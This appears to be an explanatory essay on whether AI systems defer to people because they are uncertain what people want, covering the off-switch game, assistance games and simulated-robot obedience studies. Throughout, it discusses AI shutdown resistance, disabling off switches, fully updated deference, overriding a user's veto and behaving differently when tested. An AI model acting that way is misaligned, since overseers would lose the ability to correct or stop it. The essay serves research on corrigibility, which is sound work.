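# Evidence That AI Systems Defer to People Because They Are Uncertain What People Want

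## The proposal and the rival explanations of deference

In AI safety research, a system defers when it accepts a human's correction, veto or shutdown in place of its own choice. One proposal for getting capable systems to defer is to leave them uncertain about what the people they serve want. Such a system has reason to ask before it acts and to stop when someone objects, because the objection gives it information it lacks. Researchers expressed this idea mathematically in 2016. It is much less clear whether the idea explains anything about the assistants people now use, since several other mechanisms would produce the same behaviour.

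Suppose an assistant has access to a small team's shared folder, and a user types "clean up the folder". The assistant lists the contents, finds forty old drafts and a few duplicate spreadsheets, then stops to ask whether it may delete the drafts.

The natural reading is that the assistant asked because it was unsure what the user wanted, but training on similar examples could also explain the question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for how its models should behave, contains a very similar case. It describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that misunderstands the task and deletes all the files. It also gives an example of a good answer to a request to clean up an email account, in which the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from any, and to archive old promotions so that the user can recover them. A language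 model trained on enough exchanges like that one might well ask the same question about the drafts, word for word, even if nothing inside it corresponded to a doubt about what the user wanted.

### The proposal in words

Most AI research has followed what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks this is a mistake, because outside of games and puzzles nobody can write the objective down completely and correctly. A wrong objective would matter less if people could always switch the machine off, but a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent that, even without a survival instinct. Russell's lecture slides give the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so disabling its off switch helps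 it complete the task.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) changed the robot so that it aims at whatever is good for the human but does not know exactly what that is. In their model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Three terms from decision theory recur in this literature, and the folder example can explain them all. The user's utility is a score for how good each outcome is to her, such as the drafts being deleted, kept or archived. The assistant cannot see these scores, so it has a belief, meaning a set of probabilities over what they might be. "Belief" here doesn't imply consciousness, since even a spreadsheet could store these probabilities. The assistant might give an 80% probability that she wants the drafts gone and 20% that somebody still needs them.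 Then she types "stop". A user who wanted the drafts gone would seldom do that, so the probabilities shift heavily towards the drafts being needed. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

The argument for deference follows from that shift. Suppose the assistant proposes the deletion and waits. If the user allows it, the deletion is probably good for her. If she stops it, the deletion would probably have been bad for her, so an assistant whose only aim is her good loses nothing by stopping. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, this argument holds even when the robot is highly confident in its plan, provided the human chooses well. But the robot must have some doubt. If it is entirely certain, it has nothing to learn from the human's decision, and if it also expects her to make mistakes, it does better to overrule her.

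So the incentive comes from both uncertainty about the person's preferences and the assumption that the person is reasonably good at acting on them. Their example of a case where that assumption fails is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because a press would reveal almost nothing about whether the car was driving badly.

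The human's decision also has to count as evidence about what she wants. A power cut in the middle of the deletion would stop the assistant as surely as the user could, but it would tell the assistant nothing about the drafts. If the robot's designers model the human as stopping things at random, waiting for her is never better than the better of acting and quitting. Russell observes in the 2022 essay that when an agent has no prospect of learning more about what people want, its uncertainty drops out of the calculation, and it behaves just like an agent that is certain of the average of all the possibilities. Doubt therefore produces deference only where the agent expects people to resolve some of it. To find this mechanism in a language model, a researcher would have to show both that the model has a measurable doubt about the user's wishes and that it acts as though the user's answer bears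 on that doubt.

Russell condensed the proposal into three principles in *Human Compatible* (2019) and restated them in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The principles are that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, that it starts out uncertain what those are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Behaviour here includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction, so a user who watches the assistant open the drafts folder and doesn't object has also supplied evidence. The general framework is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows at the start.

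### Uncertain about what?

AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that their systems would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of actions. Russell complains that they still assumed perfect knowledge of the objective. The proposal concerns value uncertainty, the neglected uncertainty about what the person wants. An assistant that asks about the drafts may be uncertain about something other than what the person wants.

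An AI system can also have reason to defer because it lacks a fact, even when it knows what the user wants. It may know that the user would want the drafts kept if there were no backup, but be unable to tell whether a backup exists. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew the human's utility exactly could still choose something disastrous because it lacked one fact that the human has. Such a robot should let her stop it, even though it is certain of her values.

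Factual mistakes can also do damage that no amount of value uncertainty would prevent. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reproduced a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted people's files. According to Sottiaux, the model had most often tried to change the setting that names the user's home directory to point to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. On that account, the model was wrong about what it was deleting, so it could have deleted the same files even if it had known everything about the user's wishes.

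Or the assistant may not know what a word refers to. If the team has two folders called "Drafts", "the drafts folder" could mean either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines such doubts in dialogues where an architect gives instructions and a builder places blocks. One question that arises is which plane to mirror the blocks across. The builder can need to ask this even when sure that the architect wants a symmetrical structure.

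An assistant may also fully understand what two people want and not know whose instruction takes priority. For example, the user may want the drafts deleted while a standing instruction from the team's administrator forbids deletions in shared folders. OpenAI's rules rank instructions in a chain of command, with the company's own above a developer's and a developer's above a user's. Doubt about priority can also be mistaken for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a test environment in which models had resisted shutdown, and asks whether a model there was protecting itself or had merely read the task as more important than the instruction to allow shutdown.

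A rough way to isolate value uncertainty is to imagine that the assistant has every relevant fact, it is clear what every word refers to, and nobody disputes whose instructions count. Any remaining doubt about what to do is doubt about what the person wants.

The test does not sort actual cases cleanly. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a method for evaluating how models handle ambiguous requests, includes an example query that depends on the words "performance" and "seniority". Seniority could mean age or rank, and the method treats the choice as a preference of the user. That seems right, because settling what she means by "senior" also settles what she wants. The same is true of "old drafts". *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for clarifying questions, sorts ambiguity into five kinds. Unclear goals have their own category, but subjective standards of evaluation share one with unfamiliar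 names and assumptions about background knowledge. These choices are sensible for building a better assistant, but they make uncertainty-based deference harder to identify, because a model can score well on such a benchmark by detecting vague nouns.

### Asking and yielding

An assistant can ask the user whether to delete the drafts and still not defer to her. She might say no, and the assistant might delete them anyway. Or she might say yes, then change her mind halfway through and type "stop", and the assistant might finish the job because it already has her permission.

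Querying means asking a person for information before acting, and deference means letting the person's decision stand. An assistant can also defer without querying, if it never asks anything but halts the moment anyone objects. Russell's slides list deferring to the human, asking permission and allowing the human to switch the robot off as three separate behaviours that an assistance game should produce.

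The off-switch game tends to blur the difference between asking and obeying. Its cooperative move combines announcing a plan, waiting, and obeying the answer, so the robot cannot ask and then ignore the reply, as real systems can. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates these steps by adding a shutdown instruction to an assistance game and giving the robot explicit moves for blocking its own shutdown and for causing it. A well-designed agent should do neither, and should keep working effectively when nobody wants it to stop.

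This matters for interpreting the evidence, because clarifying questions are easier to count than shutdowns are to stage. An agent that has no intention of yielding can also find questions useful. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute over Russell's proposal, includes a comic dialogue in which an AI bent on filling the universe with paperclips asks the humans for their favourite colour, then kills them and makes the paperclips red. The AI sincerely asks about their preferences but does not defer to them.

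### Four explanations for one behaviour

When an assistant stops at the drafts, or halts because someone told it to, four explanations compete:

- Uncertainty-based deference: the assistant is unsure what the user wants and treats her decision as information about it.
- Trained imitation: the assistant asks or stops because similar text or situations in training went that way, and its own uncertainty makes no difference to the behaviour.
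- A fixed rule of obedience: the assistant yields because of a standing commitment to yield to certain people, however sure it is of what they want.
- Approval or testing: the assistant yields because it expects approval for doing so, or expects that someone is testing it.

Everything a language model does comes from training, so "trained imitation" needs a narrower meaning. A model that learned from thousands of well-placed questions might have picked up only a surface pattern, such as asking for confirmation when it sees the word "delete". It might instead have learned to track its own doubt about the user, because that doubt predicts well when the questions occur. Only the surface pattern counts as imitation in the sense used here. The two differ in what the behaviour now depends on, which a training record alone can't show.

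AI developers do write fixed rules for their systems. OpenAI's rules forbid the assistant to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals, and this prohibition has the highest rank, so neither developers nor users can override it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its approach more fully in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values it trains towards. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". They want Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake, so that the commitment holds even if Claude rejects the arguments for it. They also say they are not asking for blind obedience, and Claude may object openly or decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent.

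Most of the uncertainty in the constitution's argument is Anthropic's. The company cannot yet verify whether its training produced good values, so it wants a model that accepts correction in either case. If the training works as intended, Claude will allow a shutdown even when it is certain what the user wants, and the off-switch argument won't be the reason. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also leaves out preference uncertainty by design. It models an agent and its human overseer without trying to learn what the human wants, and studies when to apply limited human oversight.

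OpenAI and Anthropic evidently take seriously the possibility that models defer to gain approval or because they are being tested. OpenAI tells its models to act as though side effects are real even when they are probably in a simulation, and Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is observing. These instructions would have little point if the companies were sure that models behave the same way in real use as in tests.

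Several of these explanations could apply to the same system. The constitution asks Claude to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", which sounds like deference from uncertainty. It also asks for a commitment to oversight that is meant to hold without that uncertainty. An assistant could ask about the drafts because it is unsure what the user wants, and obey "stop" because it is committed to oversight.

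### Cause and safety

The debate involves two questions that people on both sides tend to confuse. The first is whether uncertainty about what people want causes AI systems to defer to them. The second is whether deference from that cause is enough to keep people safe.

Even if uncertainty about what people want causes an AI to defer to them, the proposal may not be safe. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces a debate about it between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's objection, known as fully updated deference, is that an agent that can learn all it needs from people does better to resist shutdown, finish learning and then act on what it has learned. Russell replied that the disaster in the paperclip story requires an agent that had ruled out people's real wishes from the beginning. They disagree about whether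 an agent uncertain about human values could end up with a wrong picture of them that nobody can correct. Neither disputes that uncertainty would drive the agent's behaviour up to that point, so demonstrating the mechanism in a present-day assistant would do little to settle their disagreement.

A system that defers for some reason other than uncertainty about what people want is not necessarily dangerous, either. An assistant that obeys "stop" under a fixed rule, with no model of the user's wishes, may be safe to leave alone with a shared folder. Its safety then depends on whether it keeps following the rule under pressure and whether the right people are giving the orders.

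Uncertainty causes deference only under certain conditions, which can cease to hold. *The Veto Variable* (2026) collects these conditions from earlier work. The agent's uncertainty must be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The human's interventions must be sensible enough to serve as a signal, and the agent must not have a better source for the same information. For example, an assistant that can read a user's email may find out there what she wants done with the drafts, and it then learns much less from her typing "stop".

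## What the theory predicts an observer would see

The off-switch game is simple enough to solve by hand. The solution gives the size of the robot's incentive to defer and shows how it depends on the robot's belief and on the person overseeing it. This helps in weighing evidence because the four explanations of deference differ mainly on when asking should increase, decrease or stop. A single occasion when an assistant pauses to ask about the drafts fits all four equally well.

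### The incentive to wait

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign a payoff to each of the robot's three moves. U is the utility to the human of the action the robot is considering, such as deleting the forty drafts, and only the human knows its value.

- Acting at once pays U, whatever that turns out to be.
- Switching off pays 0, which stands for leaving things as they are.
- Proposing the action and waiting pays U if the human lets the action proceed, and 0 if she switches the robot off.

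The robot and the human share these payoffs. A function π(U) describes how she behaves when the robot waits: it gives the chance that she lets the action proceed if its utility to her is U. The letter E stands for an average over everything the robot thinks possible, weighted by probability. The incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is the payoff the robot expects from waiting minus the payoff it expects from the better of its two alternatives, acting at once or switching itself off. The robot should wait when Δ is positive, and Δ is also the most expected payoff it should give up for the chance to ask.

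Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the user wants the drafts gone, which would make deleting them worth 1 to her, and a 20% chance that somebody still needs them, which would make deleting them worth −3. Deleting without asking is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so an assistant that couldn't ask would go ahead. If it asks and she always decides correctly, it deletes the drafts only when nobody needs them, and the average rises to 0.8. The increase, Δ, is 0.6, which equals the expected harm that her veto prevents (0.2 × 3).

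Theorem 1 of the paper covers every belief the robot might hold, provided the human is rational, meaning that she lets the action proceed when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Δ is then never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. Waiting removes the bad outcomes if the robot would otherwise have acted, and lets in the good ones if it would otherwise have switched itself off. Only a robot that is certain gains nothing, and it loses by waiting if she might choose wrongly. (The paper prints the two cases of its formula for a certain robot the wrong way round, but the result follows directly from the definition of Δ.)

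### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes stop things they would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). The number β measures how error-prone she is. With β close to zero she is rational, and with β very large she might as well toss a coin. They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. So μ is the robot's best estimate of what the action is worth to her, and σ measures its value uncertainty. Theorem 2 states that

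Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely she becomes to allow the action when its utility to her rises slightly. Its average, E[π′], roughly measures how well her decisions follow her interests. C is the event that she corrects the robot, either by stopping an action it would have taken or by allowing one it would have dropped, and Pr(C) is its probability. The term |μ| is the absolute value of the robot's estimate.

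A standard identity for normal distributions gives E[π(U)U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the chance that she stops the action. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth zero, so the original expression is unchanged. Its first term, μE[π], equals −|μ| times the chance that she lets the action proceed.

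The term |μ|Pr(C) is the loss the robot would expect if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, overrode it as often as the human does. The term σ²E[π′] is the gain it expects because the human's decisions depend on U.

The general picture does not depend on the normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that what the robot should do depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each of those cases. In the folder example, suppose the user decides correctly 90% of the time in both cases. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.66, still far better than the 0.2 from deleting at once. The assistant should keep deferring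 to the user until her accuracy falls to about 57%.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a step in which the robot forms its belief. The human first tells the robot some of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot infers her tastes from these and then decides whether to propose a new recipe, use it unasked or do nothing. They prove that when the human is imperfectly rational, deferring can be the robot's best move only if it has some uncertainty about her utility. In 1,000 simulations where the robot received 30 noisy preferences, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never deferred, whereas robots that kept a spread of possibilities sometimes did.

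That simulation mostly confirms the proof rather than adding to it, because its robots were programmed to maximise expected utility. The paper also labels the robot with a single estimate a neural network, and concludes that designers should avoid models that provide no measure of uncertainty. This tells us little about current assistants, because a neural network can carry information about its own uncertainty. Experiments are needed to show whether a given language model uses that information when it decides to ask.

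### The example in numbers

When the human is rational, Theorem 2 reduces to Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The table applies this formula to several beliefs. It also includes two humans who misjudge U by a normally distributed error, as in Benavoli and colleagues' model, and one who ignores U and tosses a coin. The last column assumes that asking reduces the payoff by 0.05, perhaps because it interrupts the human.

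| Mean of the robot's belief | Standard deviation | The human | Δ | Does the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Rational | 0.396 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Rational | 0.083 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | Rational | 0.004 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Rational | 0.399 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Rational | 0.008 | No |
| 1 | 2 | Error with standard deviation 2 | 0.168 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | Error with standard deviation 4 | −0.064 | No |
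| 1 | 2 | Tosses a coin | −0.500 | No |

### Signatures

A pattern of behaviour is a signature of uncertainty-based deference if the theory predicts it and at least one rival explanation doesn't. Several patterns in the table seem to meet this test.

The theory predicts that a robot will defer more when it is less certain what people want. In the first three rows, the robot's best estimate stays at 1 and only its doubt changes. Cutting the standard deviation to a quarter makes the incentive to defer almost a hundred times smaller. If asking carries even a small penalty, the robot stops asking at some point as its doubt shrinks. An observer who records only whether the robot asked may therefore see a sudden switch rather than a gradual decline.

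Deference should fall as the expected value of acting moves away from zero. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, Δ is 0.399 when the robot considers the action equally likely to help or harm, and 0.008 when it expects a benefit of 2 or a harm of 2, because the formula depends only on the size of μ. A robot that is fairly sure the user would hate an action should therefore drop it without asking. An assistant that asks whether it may wipe a user's entire home directory, when she only wanted her drafts tidied, is not behaving as the theory predicts.

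A system should defer more to a more competent overseer, meaning one whose decisions better follow her own interests. Rank and general intelligence matter only if they affect this. The way a system elicits her decisions can also make her look less competent than she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* examines people who must choose between two options that they cannot rank. They may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot learning from those choices would conclude that they are error-prone. Developers commonly train language models on forced choices of this kind. An experiment on competence should therefore let people answer that they have no preference, or it may mistake the inconsistency caused by forced choices for incompetence.

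The theory predicts that an assistant will ask less often as asking becomes more of a burden. The original game assumes that asking imposes no burden. Benavoli and colleagues show that when messages do impose one, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. This doesn't apply to stopping when she says "stop", because she has already made the effort to send the message. An assistant could therefore become much less willing to ask a busy user while remaining just as willing to obey her.

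The incentive to defer should disappear if the shutdown signal is random. If the human decides by tossing a coin, E[π′] is zero, so only the loss remains, and making the robot more uncertain doesn't help. In the table, the robot would do better to act without waiting. A safety engineer would like the machine to stop when a faulty timer trips as well as when the user objects, but a robot that deferred only because it was uncertain about values would have no reason to stop for the timer.

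The human's answers should also change the robot's later behaviour. If the robot's initial belief about the action's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, its estimate drops to about −1.28 when a rational human stops it and rises to about 2.02 when she allows the action. A robot that was refused a deletion and proposed it again the next morning, in the same circumstances, would be ignoring what it had learned. If the idea is extended beyond the one-round game, a refusal concerning the January drafts should also affect how the robot treats the February drafts, to the extent that the same reasons are likely to apply.

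The robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so more asking is not necessarily better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a designer who makes the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The robot then has more incentive to wait, but it produces less value for the customer, and that value falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. Frequent questions could therefore come from a badly calibrated system, or from one that doesn't track its own uncertainty at all.

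### What the rival explanations predict

An agent can also wait in an off-switch game because of what it is built to value, rather than because it is uncertain what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent a small set of built-in utilities and proves that these are enough to make it accept correction in a version of the game.

Varying the situation helps distinguish the causes of deference. The entries in the next table are inferences from the models above and the definitions of the four explanations. None of the papers discussed here compares all four.

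| Change in the situation | Uncertainty-based deference | Trained imitation | Fixed rule of obedience | Approval or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More doubt about the user's wishes, same wording | More asking and waiting | No change | No change | No change unless an evaluator could notice |
| Action clearly good or clearly bad on average | Less | Depends on cues such as the word "delete" | No change | More where a mistake would look bad |
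| More competent overseer | More | Only if training examples linked deference to signs of competence | No change, since authority matters and skill doesn't | Depends on whose approval matters |
| Higher cost of asking | Less asking | Only if training examples showed this | No change in obeying "stop" | Less asking if questions annoy the user |
| Random shutdown signal | No reason to wait or yield | Yields if the signal looks familiar | Yields if the rule covers the signal | Yields if someone seems to be watching |
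| An answer to one question | Changes similar decisions later | Changes them only where similar training examples did | Settles the present case only | Changes behaviour that the person is likely to see |

If an assistant asks less when questions are a burden, that is weak evidence that it is uncertain what people want, because an assistant that seeks approval would also learn not to pester people. It might equally learn to ask too much. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a robot that picks whichever proposal the human is most likely to accept. The paper calls this strategy "corporate" because repeated use would produce many messages, and companies that charge by use profit from those.

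Trained imitation is harder to distinguish from deference caused by uncertainty. Good human assistants ask more when they are unsure and less when the boss is busy, so a model trained on their conversations could reproduce both patterns from the wording alone. The most useful tests give the model few cues in the wording. A researcher might keep the text fixed and alter the model's internal confidence, or tell the model that a "stop" came from a random timer, a situation few training conversations would cover.

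The random timer also helps to identify a fixed rule if the rule covers shutdown signals from any source. If the rule covers only orders from people, the assistant would ignore the timer, just as an uncertain agent might. The researcher would then need another test, such as checking whether the assistant's deference to an authorised user changes when it learns that she often answers carelessly.

### Why one failed prediction is not decisive

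Each prediction depends on the robot being uncertain about what the human wants, and on several assumptions about the human, the available information and how the robot reasons. If a prediction fails, any of these could be false.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its File Deletion Game, a user wants help deleting files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to work only on 1.0 or only on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Compatible code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code written for 2.0 crashes 1.0, for a payoff of −5, while code written for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0, for a payoff of −1.

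Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the user faces an even chance of 3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or 5, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. So under the best plan, the assistant bypasses a rational user half the time, even though it shares her goals and lacks information that she has.

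Part of the benefit comes from what the user can infer from being asked. If the assistant asks only when it has modern code, she knows which code she would be approving. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything relevant that it knows, and need never defer to a human who knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Real cases usually lie between these extremes, where a better-informed user can get less deference. In a variant with a third version of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one of its two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

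Communication can have the same effect. In another example from the paper, the assistant has one of three types of code, and the user sees one of four equally likely situations. Types 1 and 2 each have probability p, and type 3 has probability 1 − 2p. Each entry in the next table is a payoff multiplied by the probability of the code type, which makes p cancel out. The average payoff is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

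| The user's situation | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Second | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Third | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| Fourth | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant can't tell her anything, the best plan is always to wait. She approves only in the fourth situation, so the average is 30/4, or 7.5. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it can use them to distinguish type 1 from type 2, wait for her decision on those, and run type 3 without asking. The average rises to 39/4, or 9.75, but the assistant now defers only with probability 2p, which can be arbitrarily small. With three messages, it can identify every type to her and return to always deferring.

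With these exact payoffs, an assistant that always waits can also reach 39/4 by using the same message for type 3 as for type 2. Changing the entry for type 3 in the third situation from 1 to 1.5 breaks the tie. Running type 3 without asking is then strictly better, and the rest of the pattern stays the same.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples, but their basic setting, in which the person and the AI each know things the other doesn't, is common. A coding agent may have read thousands of files that its user has never opened, and she may know things about the project that no file records. If the agent acts without asking her, it may still have been as uncertain about what she wants as the theory requires.

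The theory also makes assumptions about how the robot reasons. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that the argument for deference relies on a well-known result that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. That result holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent can rationally avoid information if it gives extra weight to the worst case, because the evidence might mislead it, or if it thinks its own updating might go wrong. Neth thinks a sufficiently advanced system would doubt its own updating, since exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical mechanism can fail.

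Neth's other objection applies even to an ideal reasoner. Suppose a robot is considering booking a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her true preference. But if her answer is wrong with probability ε, because the robot mishears her or she is deceiving herself, asking and obeying is worth 40.5 − 41ε. This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, so a robot that expects her to be wrong 2% of the time should book without deferring to her.

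At that error rate, the robot could still listen to her, but her answer would not change what it did. Even after a "no", it would expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 to her, because it would attribute much of the refusal to error. In Neth's terms, a robot can value information without deferring, since deferring means giving up the option to hear the answer and ignore it. An observer might see such a robot ask, hear "no" and book anyway. That would be strong evidence against deference, but it would not show that the robot was certain what she wanted.

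In a one-round game, the robot loses no future opportunities when the human switches it off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay that tests the game's assumptions, points out that if more rounds follow, shutdown also ends the robot's chances to learn and act. An agent on a long task may therefore resist a shutdown that it would have accepted on the last step.

With this many exceptions, a defender of the theory could explain away almost any result, so researchers need to fix the assumptions before running the experiment. They can show the person everything the assistant sees, tell the assistant how often the person's answers are wrong, end the task after one decision and set an explicit penalty for asking. Neth's objection then predicts that, in the hotel case, an assistant told that Alice's answers are wrong 1% of the time should ask, and one told 2% should book. Present systems are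 unlikely to be that precise, and the difference in payoff is tiny, so a practical test would use error rates much further apart. If an assistant deferred at the low rate and acted at the high one, and the switching point moved when its doubt about her wishes changed, a fixed rule of obedience would not easily explain the result.

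## Whether deference lasts as the agent learns

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but an assistant may work for the same person for months and learn something about her from every approval and refusal. If it defers because it is unsure what she wants, it should defer less as it gets to know her, and it may eventually stop deferring altogether.

### Where the robot stops deferring

Suppose an action is worth +1 to the user with probability p and −1 otherwise, and she judges it correctly 90% of the time. If the robot acts at once, the action is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. If the robot waits for her decision, it gains 1 with probability 0.9p, when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 1 with probability 0.1(1 − p), when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p), or p − 0.1. Dropping the action is worth 0.

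So the robot should wait only while p is between 0.1 and 0.9. At p = 0.8, waiting is worth 0.7 and acting is worth 0.6, so it defers. At p = 0.95, waiting is worth 0.85 and acting is worth 0.9, so it acts without waiting for her. The upper limit equals her accuracy, so if she were right 99% of the time, the robot would keep deferring until it was 99% sure.

Her refusal stops making a difference at the same point. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that the action is good, a refusal lowers it to 0.31, and the robot drops the action. If it starts at 0.95, a refusal lowers the probability only to 0.68, so the robot would act anyway, like Neth's hotel-booking robot.

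The robot needs very few answers to reach that point. Suppose it starts with a 0.5 probability that she wants old drafts deleted, and each of her answers has an independent 90% chance of being right. Each approval then multiplies the odds by nine. One approval raises the probability to 0.9 and a second raises it to 0.988, after which the robot has no reason to ask about old drafts again. In practice her answers won't be independent. If she approved both lists without reading them, the second approval adds almost no evidence, and a robot that counts it in full will stop asking too soon.

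At p = 1, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9. This corresponds to the off-switch game with a robot that is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in a corollary that waiting is optimal for such a robot only when the human is fully rational.

### Obedience in simulated robots

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that learns from a long series of orders. In each round, a human orders one of ten actions, and the robot carries out the order or does something else. Ten numbers, called features, describe each action. The human's preferences are ten weights, and an action's value to her is the weighted sum of its features. Only she knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from her orders.

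The person sometimes orders an action that isn't the best one for her. The simulation sets β, which measures how error-prone she is, to 2, so she is about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth 2 less to her. The robot receives every order without having to ask, so the experiment measures whether it defers but not whether it would ask for orders.

As the robot learned the weights, its obedience fell, until it followed her orders only when they were the best ones available. It earned more for her than a robot that obeyed every order. Milli and colleagues also prove that any robot of this kind eventually behaves this way if its estimate of the weights converges on the true values, so its obedience should level off at the rate at which the human's orders are optimal. If the human were perfectly rational, the ideal robot would never disobey.

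This adds a prediction to those of the one-round game. An assistant that learns from a careless overseer should end up less obedient than one that learns from a careful overseer. Its obedience may take longer to decline, though, because careless orders are also worse evidence of what the overseer wants.

The robot in these simulations acted on whichever weights made the orders so far most probable, instead of keeping a full posterior. After a single order, such a robot is at least as obedient as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights. A wrong guess about how error-prone the person is doesn't affect its choices, because the guess only scales all the weights up or down together. It does affect an ideal Bayesian robot, which balances the person's orders against its initial beliefs. So two agents could see the same orders and differ in obedience because they process them differently.

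Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When the list left out some features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse for the human than a robot that obeyed blindly. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than with the right list and still ended up with the best possible results. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

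The folder example shows why a missing feature has this effect. Suppose the assistant tracks each draft's age and size but cannot represent whether a client has commented on it. The user keeps rescuing drafts with client comments. These rescues follow no pattern in age or size, so they look like mistakes to the assistant. If it is also estimating her accuracy, the more rescues it sees, the more error-prone she seems, and the less reason it has to defer to her.

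Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its list is incomplete. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds. For each order separately, it finds the weights that best explain that order and checks whether they would have produced it. If the list is complete, they nearly always should. If the share of matches is clearly below one, the robot keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate.

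For example, suppose a robot considers only the number of files removed, and can remove none, half or all of them. If she likes removing files, the best choice is to remove all of them, and if she dislikes it, the best choice is to remove none. No weight on that feature makes removing half the single best choice, so if she orders half, she must care about something the robot hasn't considered. In the simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But the features of the actions varied at random in every round, so a missing feature had ten chances to affect the orders. Ten rounds of filing, by contrast, might never involve a draft with client comments.

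### Fully updated deference

The simulated robots disobey because of what they have already learned, but Yudkowsky objects that an agent able to think ahead may resist shutdown because of what it expects to learn later.

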